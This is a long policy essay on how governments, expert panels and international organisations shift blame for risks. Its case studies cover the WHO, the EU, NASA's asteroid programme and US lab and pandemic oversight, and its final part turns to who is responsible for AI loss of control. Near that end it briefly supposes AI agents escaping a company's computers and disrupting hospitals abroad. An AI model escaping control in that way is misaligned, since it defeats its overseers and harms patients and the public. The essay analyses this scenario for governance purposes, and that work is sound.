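Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, told the UK's Covid-19 inquiry in 2023 that the phrase "following the science" had become a millstone around the scientific advisers' necks. It made them appear responsible for choices about schools and businesses that elected politicians had made.

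Visible disagreement with experts may also increase the blame a government gets. In a survey of 1,002 people in Hong Kong after the pandemic, those who thought officials and medical experts had disagreed were more likely to blame the government for what went wrong. The survey doesn't show whether the blame or the perceived disagreement came first, since people who already disliked the government may have been quicker to notice disagreements.

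### Better decisions or shared blame

A committee can both improve a decision and spread the blame for it, so we can infer little about an official's motive from the fact that she consulted one. Suppose the director appoints five battery engineers to advise on the barge. She needs their expertise, and their signatures will also help protect her from blame if the barge burns.

We could learn more from the timing and wording of her request. If she wants to learn something, we would expect her to ask before she has decided, let the engineers see the whole design, and put questions to them that could have an unwelcome answer. If she asks after promising the company a permit, and only whether the cooling system meets an existing standard, the engineers can hardly change the decision. A narrow question may also be good practice, since Phillips objected to scientists being drawn into policy. It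 therefore matters who answers the questions that the panel was not asked.

The novel medicines in Moffitt's study tend to combine uncertain evidence with exposure to blame, which makes it hard to tell whether the FDA consults committees to learn or to avoid blame. A better test would compare many pairs of medicines with equally uncertain evidence, where only one in each pair had drawn attention from newspapers or Congress. If the FDA consulted a committee more often about the one that had drawn attention, avoiding blame would be the more likely reason. If attention made no difference, but the FDA consulted more often when the evidence was weaker, the case for learning would be stronger. Since 2007, American law has required the FDA to refer medicines with new active ingredients to a committee or explain why it did not, so newer decisions are weaker evidence of what officials would choose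 freely.

The use of expert committees can be judged by its results as well as its motives. Researchers could compare medicines that went to a committee with similar ones that did not, to see which group later needed more safety warnings or withdrawals. No such comparison is possible for the harbour, because there is only one barge and a fire will probably never happen. The director could still publish her questions to the engineers and their advice before she decides. She would then have to explain any decision that went against the advice, and residents could see whether anyone had asked what happens if the cooling fails.

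## How international organisations and member states shift blame to each other

Suppose the country where the battery barge is moored belongs to a Ports Council, an international organisation of forty coastal states that publishes safety guidelines. If the barge burns, the minister can blame both the Harbour Safety Office and the Council, whose guidelines never mentioned batteries. The Council's staff can reply that its member states wrote the guidelines and that inspecting harbours is a national job. Residents could not tell who was right without knowing how the Council makes decisions.

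### Whom Europeans hold responsible

Most research on this problem concerns the European Union. *Blaming Europe?* (Hobolt and Tilley, 2014) mainly examines how citizens divide responsibility between the EU and their national governments. To hold somebody to account, voters have to decide which level of government is responsible and then find someone at that level to vote against.

*Blaming Europe?* (Hobolt 2012), a lecture given before the book appeared, presents a 2009 survey of about 27,000 people. The table shows, in per cent, whom they held responsible for four policies.

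| Policy | National government | Both | EU | Nobody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health care | 70 | 20 | 8 | 2 |
| The economy | 55 | 26 | 18 | 2 |
| Immigration | 45 | 35 | 18 | 3 |
| Interest rates | 37 | 33 | 26 | 4 |

*Who's in charge?* (2014), an article based on survey data from all 27 EU member states, found that people roughly knew which powers belonged to the EU and which to national governments. For example, governments run their own health services, while the European Central Bank sets interest rates for countries that use the euro. But people's feelings about the EU influenced their answers about who was responsible more than the actual division of powers did. Supporters of the EU tended to absolve it of blame for poor results, while opponents tended to blame it. Newspaper readers' answers were closer to the views of experts.

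The British, German and Irish heads of government very rarely blamed the EU in their speeches on the economy between 2008 and 2012, even during the euro crisis, according to an analysis of every such speech reported by Hobolt. They preferred to say that Europe was jointly responsible, and they claimed credit for successes at home. A leader who helps make decisions in Brussels may find it awkward to denounce those decisions.

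Voters who do blame the EU have no obvious way to punish it. Hobolt and Tilley point out that no single party governs the EU, so voters have no government to remove at a European election. Voters instead lose trust in EU institutions as a whole. Likewise, a voter angry about the barge could vote against the minister but could only think less of the Ports Council.

### Who blames whom

In *Multilevel blame games*, Heinkelmann-Wild and Zangl (2019) base their theory of how policymakers choose whom to blame on the assumption that they prefer to blame people at another level of government. National ministers meet often and need each other's votes, so a minister who accuses a colleague from another country may lose support in the next negotiation. Accusing the European Commission, the EU's executive, is safer. Commission officials depend more on their colleagues in Brussels than on national ministers,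 so they prefer to blame governments.

An accusation also has to be believable. The Commission proposes most EU laws, and ministers and the European Parliament then decide on them, so outsiders struggle to tell who made a policy but can more easily see who carries it out. Heinkelmann-Wild and Zangl therefore argue that responsibility for implementing a policy limits blame-shifting more than responsibility for making it. The minister will find it hard to blame the Council if the Office inspects barges under the Council's guideline and misses a fault, as will the Council to blame her if its own inspectors miss it. If nobody has to carry out the policy, each side can freely blame the other.

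The study tested the theory on three migration policies that the EU had made in similar ways. Frontex, the EU's border agency, implemented the border control policy, and national authorities handled asylum claims. The third policy entitled EU citizens to social benefits in the member state where they lived. It required governments not to discriminate but needed no active implementation.

The researchers read 1,040 articles published between 2010 and 2016 in nine newspapers, eight of them from Austria, Germany, Ireland and the United Kingdom. They found 480 statements in which a policymaker blamed somebody for one of these policies, and they recorded whether each target was at the EU or the national level.

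| Policy | Who implemented it | Governments' accusations aimed at the EU level | EU officials' and politicians' accusations aimed at the EU level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Border control | Frontex | 77% of 65 | 36% of 47 |
| Asylum | National authorities | 20% of 228 | 7% of 59 |
| Social benefits | Nobody | 87% of 55 | 4% of 26 |

The results fit a mixture of two explanations: policymakers blame the other level, and implementation affects whom they blame. Governments accused the EU more often in some of the three cases than in others, which a simple habit of blaming the other level would not explain. They also disagreed with EU politicians about whom to blame for at least some of the policies, which implementation alone would not explain.

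Heinkelmann-Wild and Zangl describe the study as a check on whether the theory is plausible. They predicted high, medium and low shares without setting numerical ranges in advance, and both 20 and 36 per cent counted as medium. The asylum result may also have arisen because governments were arguing about which countries should take in refugees, which gave them reason to accuse each other whoever handled the claims.

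### Which accusations persuade people

*European Blame Games*, a 2024 book by Heinkelmann-Wild, Rittberger and colleagues, examines press coverage of ten EU failures. It counts blame from journalists and experts as well as politicians, because politicians may make accusations that nobody else repeats. Most of the blame went to particular member states in four cases, to particular EU institutions in three, and to vague targets such as "Europe" in the other three. The book argues that public debate tests accusations, so blame tends to move towards those responsible. This challenges Hood's view that the EU's complexity makes it ideal for avoiding blame. But the evidence comes from serious newspapers, and Hobolt's surveys suggest that many citizens don't follow the debate closely.

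Named EU institutions received more of the blame for failures of border control after a reform gave Frontex more power to run operations itself. Their share rose from 11 per cent before the reform, which began in 2015, to 42 per cent after it. The new powers may not be the only reason, because in the later period critics also accused Frontex of complicity in illegally turning refugees away.

Who gets blamed also depends on the kind of failure. Zangl, Heinkelmann-Wild and colleagues (2024), in *No place to hide*, argue that the public can easily identify a state that blocks a decision or breaks an agreed rule. People blamed Russia, for example, when the UN Security Council failed to act on the humanitarian crisis in Syria. If an organisation adopts a policy that turns out badly, people find it harder to single out a member state and tend to blame the organisation. They blamed the International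 Monetary Fund (IMF), which had required governments to cut spending, for recessions after the Asian financial crisis of 1997. By this reasoning, the public would blame a fire on a state that had vetoed a guideline on floating batteries, but would blame the Ports Council if all forty states had agreed on a weak guideline.

### What the World Health Organization can compel

Governments have given the World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency, little power to stop epidemics, though many people expect it to. Its main legal tool is the International Health Regulations, a treaty revised in 2005 that covered 196 countries when COVID-19 appeared. A government must notify the WHO within 24 hours of concluding that an outbreak may be an international emergency. The WHO can also ask a government to confirm reports from other sources.

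The WHO's director-general can declare a "public health emergency of international concern" after consulting an expert committee, even if the affected country objects. The accompanying recommendations are not binding. The WHO cannot enter a country without permission, seize virus samples or fine a government that hides an outbreak. Governments have a strong reason to hide one, because other countries may respond by stopping flights and trade.

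### Ebola in West Africa

The largest Ebola epidemic on record began in Guinea in December 2013, and laboratories identified the virus the following March. In June 2014 the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières said the outbreak was out of control. Emails that the Associated Press published in 2015 show that senior WHO officials had discussed declaring an emergency that month. They worried that a declaration would anger the affected countries, hurt their economies and interfere with the pilgrimage to Mecca. Margaret Chan, the director-general, declared an emergency on 8 August, when nearly 1,000 people had died. The epidemic eventually killed more than 11,300 people.

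Some of the blame was fair, because the WHO had not used a power it possessed. Its caution may also have come from an earlier mistake in the other direction. In 2009 it declared a swine flu pandemic that proved milder than many people had feared, and critics accused it of exaggerating the danger.

But member states had made a good response harder. They had approved a budget that cut the WHO's funds for outbreaks and crises from $469 million for 2012–2013 to $228 million for 2014–2015. An independent panel convened by Harvard and the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine found that national authorities had played down the outbreak for fear of panic and economic harm.

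In July 2015, a review panel chaired by Barbara Stocking, a former head of Oxfam GB, concluded that the WHO had neither the capacity nor the culture to run a full emergency response. It also criticised governments, many of which had never built the disease surveillance that the treaty required. Nearly a quarter of member states had imposed travel bans or other restrictions that the WHO had not recommended. Even so, the WHO was easier to criticise, because it had one director-general and had made its decision on a known date, while 194 member states shared responsibility for its budget.

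### COVID-19

WHO staff learned of an unexplained pneumonia in Wuhan from a notice the city's health authority posted online on 31 December 2019. They asked China for details the next day and received a reply on 3 January. By then, Chinese laboratories had decoded the virus's genome, but the government did not allow them to publish it. A team in Shanghai released the genome without permission on 11 January. Recordings obtained by the Associated Press show WHO officials complaining privately that China was sharing too little data, while the organisation praised China in public. The WHO had no power to demand the data, and its officials seem to have hoped that praise would get them more of it.

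The WHO's expert committee was divided when it met on 22 and 23 January 2020. The current director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, declared an emergency on 30 January. An independent panel led by Helen Clark and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, former leaders of New Zealand and Liberia, concluded in 2021 that he could have done so on 22 January. It also found that Chinese authorities could have acted more forcefully that month, and that many governments did little in February even though the WHO had issued its highest alert. An earlier declaration might therefore have changed less than the WHO's critics assumed.

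In January 2020, President Trump praised China's transparency. On 7 April he accused the WHO of mishandling the pandemic, and a week later he announced that he was suspending American funding. World Politics Review's *The WHO Is Trump's Latest Target in His COVID-19 Blame Game* (2020) calls the attack a flagrant attempt to distract from his own performance. Some of his complaints were valid, since the WHO had repeated Chinese statements that later proved wrong. Trump began to withdraw the United States from the WHO later that year, but President Biden stopped the process. Trump ordered a new withdrawal in January 2025, again citing the pandemic, and it took effect a year later.

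The Clark and Sirleaf panel wanted the WHO to have the power to publish information about outbreaks without a government's approval and to send investigators at short notice. Member states have not given it those powers. The Pandemic Agreement they adopted in May 2025 states that it does not let the WHO order national measures such as lockdowns or travel bans.

### Why a weak organisation is a useful target

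A politician can shift blame to an international organisation that had little power, but only if people believe it was responsible. The WHO's name and its public alarms encourage people to think that it is in charge of epidemics, so they treat it as the owner of a risk that governments mostly control. Duck of Minerva's *WHO's to Blame?* (2020), by researchers who studied voters in Latin America, says that national politicians there can effectively shift blame to international bodies, usually the World Bank or the IMF.

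International officials are also poorly placed to rebut governments that blame them. *Nicht nur wehrlose Sündenböcke!* (Heinkelmann-Wild and Zangl, 2020) lists the usual reasons: they don't face elections, the public hears less from them, and they depend on the governments that accuse them. In a laboratory experiment by Hobolt, Tilley and Wittrock (2013), voters responded to information from their national government but not from EU officials. If that also applies to the WHO, its officials could publish an accurate account of who had delayed and still persuade few people.

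Heinkelmann-Wild and Zangl nevertheless think that these organisations defend themselves when they need to. They expect officials to ignore accusations if member states control all the decisions, because other people will point out that the organisation was not responsible. If the organisation has independent power, its officials cannot deny responsibility and will try to spread it more widely. If it shares power with governments, its officials will blame the governments. The evidence covers only the European Commission, but Tedros's response to Trump was roughly what the theory predicts for a weak organisation. He asked leaders not to politicise the virus and avoided attacking the United States directly.

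Attacking an organisation can also draw attention to how little it controls. Heinkelmann-Wild and Zangl note that Trump's accusations started a debate from which the public learned about the WHO's powers. Similarly, a minister who blames the Ports Council may lead a journalist to discover that it employs no inspectors.

### When international organisations accept responsibility

The WHO has sometimes claimed more authority than its members had given it. During the 2003 outbreak of the lung disease SARS, the treaty then in force covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever. Gro Harlem Brundtland, the director-general, still advised people to postpone unnecessary travel to places including Hong Kong, Beijing and Toronto, and she publicly criticised China for reporting cases late. Canadian officials protested, and the WHO withdrew its advice about Toronto within a week. Brundtland could have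 avoided blame more easily by saying that SARS was outside the treaty.

Member states partly supported her approach. The treaty, as revised in 2005, covers new diseases and lets the WHO act on unofficial reports, but it also requires the director-general to consult the affected country and an expert committee before declaring an emergency.

The WHO also accepted some blame for its response to Ebola. Chan said in January 2015 that the world, including the WHO, had been "too slow to see what was unfolding before us". In 2016 member states approved an emergencies programme that gave the organisation a larger role in running responses on the ground. That role exposed it to blame it could not pass to governments. After a later Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, an independent commission identified 83 people accused of sexual abuse during the response and found that 21 of them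 had worked for the WHO.

The EU study contains weaker evidence of the same willingness. EU officials and politicians aimed 36 per cent of their accusations about border control at their own level. Federica Mogherini, the EU's foreign policy chief, said after deaths in the Mediterranean that "the EU has no more excuses". But some of these accusations came from members of the European Parliament who were blaming national ministers in the EU's Council, so not all of them were admissions of responsibility.

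### International bodies for AI

Governments have created several international arrangements for AI since 2024, and all of them have less emergency power than the WHO. The UN General Assembly established the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity and assess existing research. Under the founding resolution, they write an annual report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and their work covers only non-military uses. In an emergency they could publish a short brief about it, but they cannot declare an emergency, demand data from a company or tell a government what to do.

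The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which began work in November 2024, connects government bodies that test AI systems. Its mission statement describes it as "a forum that brings together technical expertise from around the world". Its members share research and run joint tests, and have since renamed the network to emphasise measurement and evaluation. During an emergency they could compare findings quickly, but the network has no power over companies. Some members, such as the EU's AI Office, have such powers in their own jurisdictions.

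The newest arrangement is between the United States and China. After a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the US announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on 25 September (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). China's statement the next day called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (The Express Tribune, *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*, 2026). The next exchange was due by November. The channel could let one government warn the other about an AI system that was out of control, but as announced, it does not make either government answerable to the other for preventing an incident.

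So none of the three is accountable for preventing an AI emergency. Many governments are also poorly prepared to tell each other about one. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries using public information up to the end of August. It found that fewer than 30 per cent had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses, and that sharing information about risks across borders was a particularly clear gap.

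Suppose AI agents escape from a company's computers in one country and disrupt hospitals in another. If the scientific panel had called such an event unlikely in its latest report, both governments could say they had relied on the world's experts, much as British ministers relied on the Southwood report about mad cow disease. If the panel had warned of the danger, it could point to that warning and to the instruction not to prescribe policy. Its members therefore have some reason to describe risks clearly, but little reason to say which government or company should act.

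Chatham House, the British policy institute, proposes giving the network of institutes a formal role in crises, with teams of technical experts who could respond across borders. It also suggests that the UN's technology office could write procedures for international AI incidents in advance. These changes would fill a gap, but the experience of Frontex suggests that they would also expose the network to more blame. Its members might reasonably ask for a guaranteed budget before accepting the role, since the WHO's experience with Ebola shows that governments can cut an organisation's emergency funds and then blame it for responding slowly.

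## Catastrophic risks that had no responsible agency until one was named

In 1990 no American agency was responsible for finding asteroids that might hit the Earth. NASA now has an office that does this, and in 2022 it changed an asteroid's orbit to show that it could. Solar storms, leaks from high-containment laboratories and pandemics have also lacked a responsible agency at times, and the US government has done less to fill those gaps. Comparing the four risks helps to show why a government makes an agency responsible for a risk, and how much difference that makes.

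### Asteroids

The first major search for asteroids that come near the Earth began only in 1973, according to The Space Review's *A History of Near-Earth Objects Research*. In 1992 a NASA workshop concluded that objects more than a kilometre wide were the greatest danger and that astronomers could find most of them within a decade. In July 1994 astronomers around the world watched pieces of a comet crash into Jupiter. Within weeks a House of Representatives committee asked NASA to catalogue the large objects that cross the Earth's orbit, and NASA opened a small office for the work in 1998.

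Congress set a harder target in 2005, when it told NASA to find 90 per cent of near-Earth objects at least 140 metres wide by 2020. The law was named after George Brown, a former chair of the House science committee. An object 140 metres wide could devastate a region, and official estimates of how often one hits range from about once in 5,000 years to once in 30,000.

At first NASA didn't want the extra work, at least not without extra money. It was spending about $4 million a year on its existing survey. NASA's *Near-Earth Object Survey and Deflection Analysis of Alternatives* (2007), a report to Congress, proposed counting only objects whose orbits pass within about 7.5 million kilometres of the Earth's. This made sense because the others were no threat, and it would have cut the number to find from about 100,000 to about 20,000. The report also described how NASA could meet the deadline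 by sharing two telescopes that other agencies might build and adding one instrument for NASA alone. But NASA recommended continuing its existing survey because it "cannot initiate a new program at this time".

NASA also held back the full 272-page study. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *NASA Tries, Fails to Withhold Planetary Defense Report*, the agency printed about 100 copies and refused requests for more, but the B612 Foundation, which campaigns for asteroid defence, obtained one and posted it online. An agency that hoped to avoid a task might well behave like this, although a shortage of money is enough to explain the recommendation itself.

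In 2008 Congress told the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) to recommend who should protect the country from an approaching asteroid and who should deflect it. According to SpacePolicyOnline's *White House Specifies Agency Responsibilities for NEO Threats*, the office replied in October 2010 that NASA would warn FEMA, FEMA would warn state and local officials, and the State Department would tell other countries. In *Prepared Statement By OSTP Director Holdren at a House Hearing*, Holdren (2013) named a body for each warning but said only that "the Administration" was committed to deflecting an asteroid if necessary.

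Scientific American's *NASA to lead global asteroid response* described NASA's duty to track asteroids as largely unfunded until then. It quoted former astronaut Rusty Schweickart, who thought the larger role would give NASA a platform for asking Congress for money. The asteroid budget rose from $4 million in 2009 to about $20 million in 2011. Part of the reason was probably President Obama's plan to send astronauts to an asteroid by 2025, which required NASA to learn more about possible targets.

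All this happened before February 2013, when an asteroid about 18 metres wide exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk and injured more than 1,000 people. NASA's asteroid budget doubled to $40 million for 2014. The explosion seems to have sped up a process that was already under way.

By then the programme had grown too large for the way NASA managed it. *NASA's Efforts to Identify Near-Earth Objects and Mitigate Hazards* (2014), a report by the agency's Office of Inspector General, found that one employee at headquarters had been overseeing 64 grants, contracts and other awards, and that the programme had no set of milestones for reaching its target. NASA estimated that it had found about 10 per cent of the 140-metre objects and admitted that it would miss the 2020 deadline. It accepted the auditors' recommendations and created the Planetary Defense Coordination Office in January 2016.

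According to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Establishes Planetary Defense Coordination Office*, the audit was part of the reason NASA created the office, though a group of the agency's advisers had suggested one with that name in 2010. Lindley Johnson, who had been running the programme, became head of the office with the title of Planetary Defense Officer. JPL, the NASA laboratory that calculates asteroid orbits, quoted Johnson as saying the new office showed that NASA was committed to "a leadership role".

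The office is best known for its DART spacecraft, which hit Dimorphos, a small asteroid that orbits a larger one, in September 2022 and shortened each orbit by about half an hour. By 2025 NASA estimated that it had found a little over 40 per cent of the 140-metre objects. The share had risen partly because the estimated number of these objects fell to about 25,000, from the 100,000 that NASA assumed in 2007. In 2022 NASA also committed about $1.2 billion, thirty times the whole asteroid budget for 2014, to NEO Surveyor, a space telescope for finding most of the remaining objects. It promised to launch the telescope by June 2028.

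The management problems have outlasted the shortage of money. The NASA Office of Inspector General still thinks that a lack of staff, structure and resources could hold back the work. The space journalist David lists the recommendations in its report, *NASA’s Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025). They include an appropriate governance structure for the planetary defense office, which NASA had created nine years earlier.

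### Solar storms

An eruption on the Sun can disturb the Earth's magnetic field and drive electric currents through long power lines. *Space Weather* (Congressional Research Service, 2020) describes a storm in 1859 that disrupted telegraphs and produced auroras as far south as Central America. A weaker one in 1989 blacked out Quebec for nine hours and melted some transformers in New Jersey. A storm like that of 1859 could now leave large areas without electricity for much longer, though experts disagree about how long.

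Several American agencies dealt with parts of the danger from solar storms. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) issued public warnings, the Air Force made forecasts for the military, and NASA and the National Science Foundation funded research. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees the reliability of the electricity grid, ordered the industry in 2013 to write standards for withstanding solar storms. The Congressional Research Service's *Space Weather* (2019) cites an estimate that federal agencies allocated nearly $350 million to space weather that year. About three-quarters of it, $264 million, went to NASA, which neither issues the public forecasts nor protects the grid.

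The PROSWIFT Act of October 2020 put many of these roles into law. SpaceNews credits a campaign of several years by four members of Congress, a Democrat and a Republican from each chamber. Two came from Colorado, where NOAA's space weather forecasters work, and a third represented the part of Alabama where NASA has a large research centre. These three could therefore help their own constituents while reducing a national danger.

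The Act's findings, now in U.S. Code's *Space weather* (2020), mention "clear roles and accountability", but the law did not put any single agency in charge. The American Institute of Physics's summary, *PROSWIFT Act*, lists six departments and agencies that share the work and two White House science bodies that coordinate them. FERC is not one of the six. If a storm wrecked hundreds of transformers, NOAA would have to answer for the forecast, and FERC and the power companies for the state of the grid, but nobody would have to answer for the overall failure. The division may still be reasonable, since forecasting the Sun and protecting transformers require different staff.

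In May 2024 the strongest geomagnetic storm in two decades hit Earth. Forecasters had warned grid operators and the power stayed on, although some farmers had trouble with the satellite signals that guide their tractors. This was an easy test, because the storm was far weaker than the one in 1859. Forecasters had also been issuing such warnings since long before 2020, so the outcome is weak evidence about the Act's effect.

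### High-containment laboratories

High-containment laboratories use sealed doors and filtered air to contain the dangerous pathogens they handle. The number of these laboratories in the United States began to rise in the 1990s and grew faster after someone mailed anthrax spores to journalists and senators in 2001. By 2008 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) register listed 1,362 laboratories at the second-highest safety level, according to The Scientist.

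Members of Congress asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for them, who was tracking this growth and its risks. GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2009) found that nobody was. Some agencies knew about the laboratories that held certain listed pathogens, but no regulator was responsible for safety in all high-containment laboratories. GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2013) found that no agency had worked out how many such laboratories the country needed.

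In June 2014 the CDC discovered that it might have exposed dozens of its own staff to live anthrax. On 11 July it announced that it had stopped shipping dangerous biological material from its high-containment laboratories. Five days later the GAO again reported that no federal body was responsible for planning and overseeing such laboratories. The GAO concluded that oversight was fragmented and that the laboratories largely policed themselves, according to Safety+Health's *High-containment labs need oversight, GAO says*.

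After a serious accident and three audits in five years, there was still no single regulator. The rules still depend largely on which pathogen a laboratory holds and whether the government pays for its work. In 2025 President Trump ordered a pause in some research that could make pathogens more harmful, and gave OSTP up to 180 days to issue new guidelines. As of July 2026 it had not released them, according to NOTUS's *The White House Is Back in the Pandemic Preparedness Game. Barely*. A former official blamed the delay on constant turnover among staff working on the subject.

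The audits may have achieved less here than at NASA because no agency had to defend its record. NASA's inspector general was criticising the agency for doing badly at a job Congress had already given it, whereas the GAO was describing a job that nobody had. The GAO asked the president's National Security Advisor to choose a body, which left the decision with an official who deals with wars and terrorism every week.

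The blame-avoidance account fits this case well, because a laboratory regulator would face much the same incentives as the director of the Harbour Safety Office. However, the departments best able to regulate these laboratories, such as Health and Defense, also run or fund many of them, so they had ordinary reasons to prefer setting their own rules, even if they never thought about a leak.

### Pandemic preparedness

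Congress created the White House Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy in December 2022, after COVID-19 had killed more than a million Americans. During his first term, Trump had closed an earlier White House pandemic team without needing anyone's permission. A president cannot abolish the new office alone because it is established in law, but TIME pointed out that he could deprive it of resources.

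The office was small, with a budget of about $2 million a year and 15 staff at its peak in 2024. It was meant to coordinate other departments, and much of its work was writing a playbook for outbreaks. Its staff left after Trump's second term began in January 2025. Several news outlets reported that Gerald Parker, a biosecurity expert, had become its director, but according to Think Global Health he had joined a separate team at the National Security Council. He resigned in July 2025, after which neither team had any staff.

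The office stayed empty for about a year. In July 2026, during a large Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, the White House put the health official Sara Brenner in charge. She had no staff, and a former White House official told NOTUS that nobody could run the office "as an army of one". KFF's *Key Global Health Positions and Officials in the U.S. Government* still listed her as director in mid-November. At the time she was also a senior counselor at the health department, according to Hindustan Times' *RFK Jr's adviser Sara Brenner and NYC oncologist Jeff Vacirca in contention*. Two weeks later the health secretary made her acting head of the FDA, the country's medicines regulator, according to CBS News' *Trump administration names Dr. Sara Brenner, an RFK Jr. ally*. If she still directs the pandemic office, its only known official now has both jobs.

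The White House told NOTUS that three of its policy councils were "together handling pandemic preparedness functions". Buzbee warned about this kind of shared responsibility. One former official said that agencies sometimes need someone to settle disagreements and decide who is in charge. The councils may be doing the work well, and the critics were former officials, some of whom had an attachment to the old office.

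The administration probably left the office empty because it disagreed with the people who had built it and saw no urgent need to replace them. The White House spokesperson criticised the "damaging Biden approach" of long lockdowns and vaccine mandates. Fear of blame is a poor explanation, because voters will hold a president responsible for a bad pandemic response whether or not the office has staff.

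The law has still had some effect, because anybody can see when the director's post is vacant, whereas it took auditors to show that nobody was overseeing the laboratories. But Congress gave the pandemic office little that could outlast a hostile president. NASA's asteroid programme has telescopes, contractors and a spacecraft under construction, all with defenders in Congress. The pandemic office consisted mainly of about fifteen people, and its work stopped when they left.

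### What led the government to act

The table shows one important warning for each risk and the main assignment of responsibility that followed.

| Risk | Warning | Assignment that followed | Who pushed for it | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroids | Comet hits Jupiter, 1994 | NASA programme office, 1998 | Scientists and a House committee | NASA leads on finding objects and giving warning |
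| Solar storms | Quebec blackout, 1989 | PROSWIFT Act, 2020 | Four legislators | Several bodies have defined roles |
| High-containment laboratories | Anthrax exposure at the CDC, 2014 | None | Auditors | No regulator covers all of them |
| Pandemics | COVID-19, from 2020 | White House office, 2022 | Congress | The office has a director but little or no staff |

A near miss does not seem to be enough to get an agency made responsible for a risk. Congress took 31 years to pass the PROSWIFT Act after the Quebec blackout, and the anthrax exposure at the CDC led to no new regulator. Congress moved much faster on pandemics, but only after a catastrophe. A near miss may have more effect when somebody has already prepared a proposal, as NASA's advisers had three years before Chelyabinsk.

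Committed legislators made a difference for asteroids and solar storms because they could keep reintroducing a bill until other members had a reason to vote for it. Their interest doesn't guarantee that one agency will be put in charge, though, because the easiest bill to pass is one that confirms the work each agency already does. The sponsors of the PROSWIFT Act would probably have met much more resistance if they had tried to move the Air Force's forecasters to NOAA.

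The other thing that helped was an agency that came to want the task, and NASA is the only clear example among the four.

### Why NASA took the job

NASA's behaviour seems hard to reconcile with the blame-avoidance account. A large asteroid impact is extremely unlikely and would bring severe blame on whoever had failed to see it coming, so on that account NASA should have tried to give the task of detecting asteroids to someone else.

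The probabilities explain part of this. If a 140-metre object hits once in 5,000 years, the chance of an impact during a four-year term is 0.08 per cent. If it hits once in 30,000 years, the chance is about 0.013 per cent. For the director of the Harbour Safety Office, the chance that the barge would burn during her term if she did nothing was 3.9 per cent. If NASA's blame for an impact were also set at 100 units, its expected blame would be less than a tenth of a unit, so even a little prestige could outweigh it.

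But low probability alone would not make anyone want the work. Unlike the director's fire prevention, NASA's effort brings visible rewards every year, whether or not an asteroid is coming. NASA can announce new discoveries, and it crashed a spacecraft into an asteroid on live television. The work also suits an agency full of astronomers and engineers, as Wilson's theory of autonomy would predict.

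NASA's change of attitude between 2007 and 2016 is more informative, because asteroid impacts had not become more likely and astronomy was already part of its mission. The biggest difference was money. NASA declined to start a new programme when Congress set a target without funding it, then claimed a leading role after the budget for this work had grown tenfold. Niskanen's theory of budgets fits this case rather well, though it fitted drones and cryptocurrency badly.

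NASA also favored some parts of the job over others. Around 2014 it was spending only about $1 million a year on ways to deflect an asteroid or protect people from one, and the 2010 plan left public warnings inside the United States to FEMA. An official who orders a city to evacuate will get a lot of blame if the asteroid misses. NASA may have been glad to avoid that blame, but FEMA already had the means to warn the public, so the division made sense anyway.

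The asteroid case is therefore consistent with the blame-avoidance account, which allows an official to accept a risk if the rewards are large enough. But it shows that the account can't be used to predict what an agency will do from a risk's rarity and severity alone. The prediction also depends on whether the agency would gain anything from the everyday work of prevention. For laboratory safety, that work is mostly inspections, which the laboratories may resent and the public will never see.

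### The selection problem

These four risks are easy to study because people have already written about them. A risk with a responsible agency produces budgets, audits and sometimes an official history, whereas a risk without one may leave only a few scientific papers. Even the laboratory risk is documented mainly because Congress asked the GAO to examine it.

Suppose scientists had recognised twenty such risks by 1990 and governments have since named a responsible agency for five of them. A researcher searching for well-documented cases might find all five of those but only two of the other fifteen. She would conclude that about 70 per cent of recognised risks eventually get a responsible agency, when the true figure is 25 per cent. She could instead underestimate the share if she searched mainly through audit reports, because auditors write about failures.

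The comparison of triggers has the same problem. All four risks had some kind of warning, so they can't show how often an agency takes on a risk when there has been no warning. All four also come from the United States, where Congress writes detailed instructions to agencies and separate auditors check the results.

A better study would list the dangers that scientists had described by some past date, such as 1990, and follow each one to the present in several countries. It would record near misses, audits, sympathetic legislators and new budgets in the same way for every risk, including those that no government ever assigned to anyone. Compiling the list would be the hardest part, since a danger outside every agency's interests in 1990 may also have had no scientist studying it.

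## Which bodies are responsible for AI loss of control and misuse

AI misuse, in which a person or group deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm, resembles arson on the battery barge. The police would look for the arsonist, and a court would punish him. AI loss of control is closer to a barge fire caused by a cooling failure. The system acts outside the control of the people responsible for it, and they cannot readily regain that control. There may be no criminal to arrest, and after such a fire residents would ask who had inspected the barge.

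An official who wants to avoid blame has more reason to accept responsibility for misuse than for loss of control. Someone who uses AI to make a nerve agent will take most of the blame, and the agency that catches them will get credit. Police forces, security services and the officials who enforce weapons and export controls are also already responsible for crimes of this kind, and they can hardly disown one because the criminal used a new tool.

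When an AI system escapes control, the public has no outsider to blame. In Bartling and Fischbacher's experiment, leaving a decision to a die protected players from blame less than leaving it to another person did. People may likewise blame whoever was supposed to be supervising the AI. Researchers also disagree about how likely loss of control is, so an official can plausibly say it is too early to act. The developer may also be a company whose help the government wants for defence or economic growth.

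The account predicts that agencies will name misuse in their mandates and leave out loss of control. If a legislature makes them deal with loss of control, the account predicts they will prefer tasks that carry little responsibility, such as collecting reports. An agency that chose to name loss of control, or asked for a duty to prevent it, would be evidence against these predictions.

### What the mandates contain

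The table quotes the most relevant wording for each body and separates its powers over companies from its own duties.

| Body | Wording | Legal basis | Power to compel | Duty to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | "equip governments with a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI" | None of its own; part of a ministry | None | None in law |
| UK sector regulators | "safety, security and robustness", one of five principles | Each regulator's own statute | Yes, within its sector | Only within its sector |
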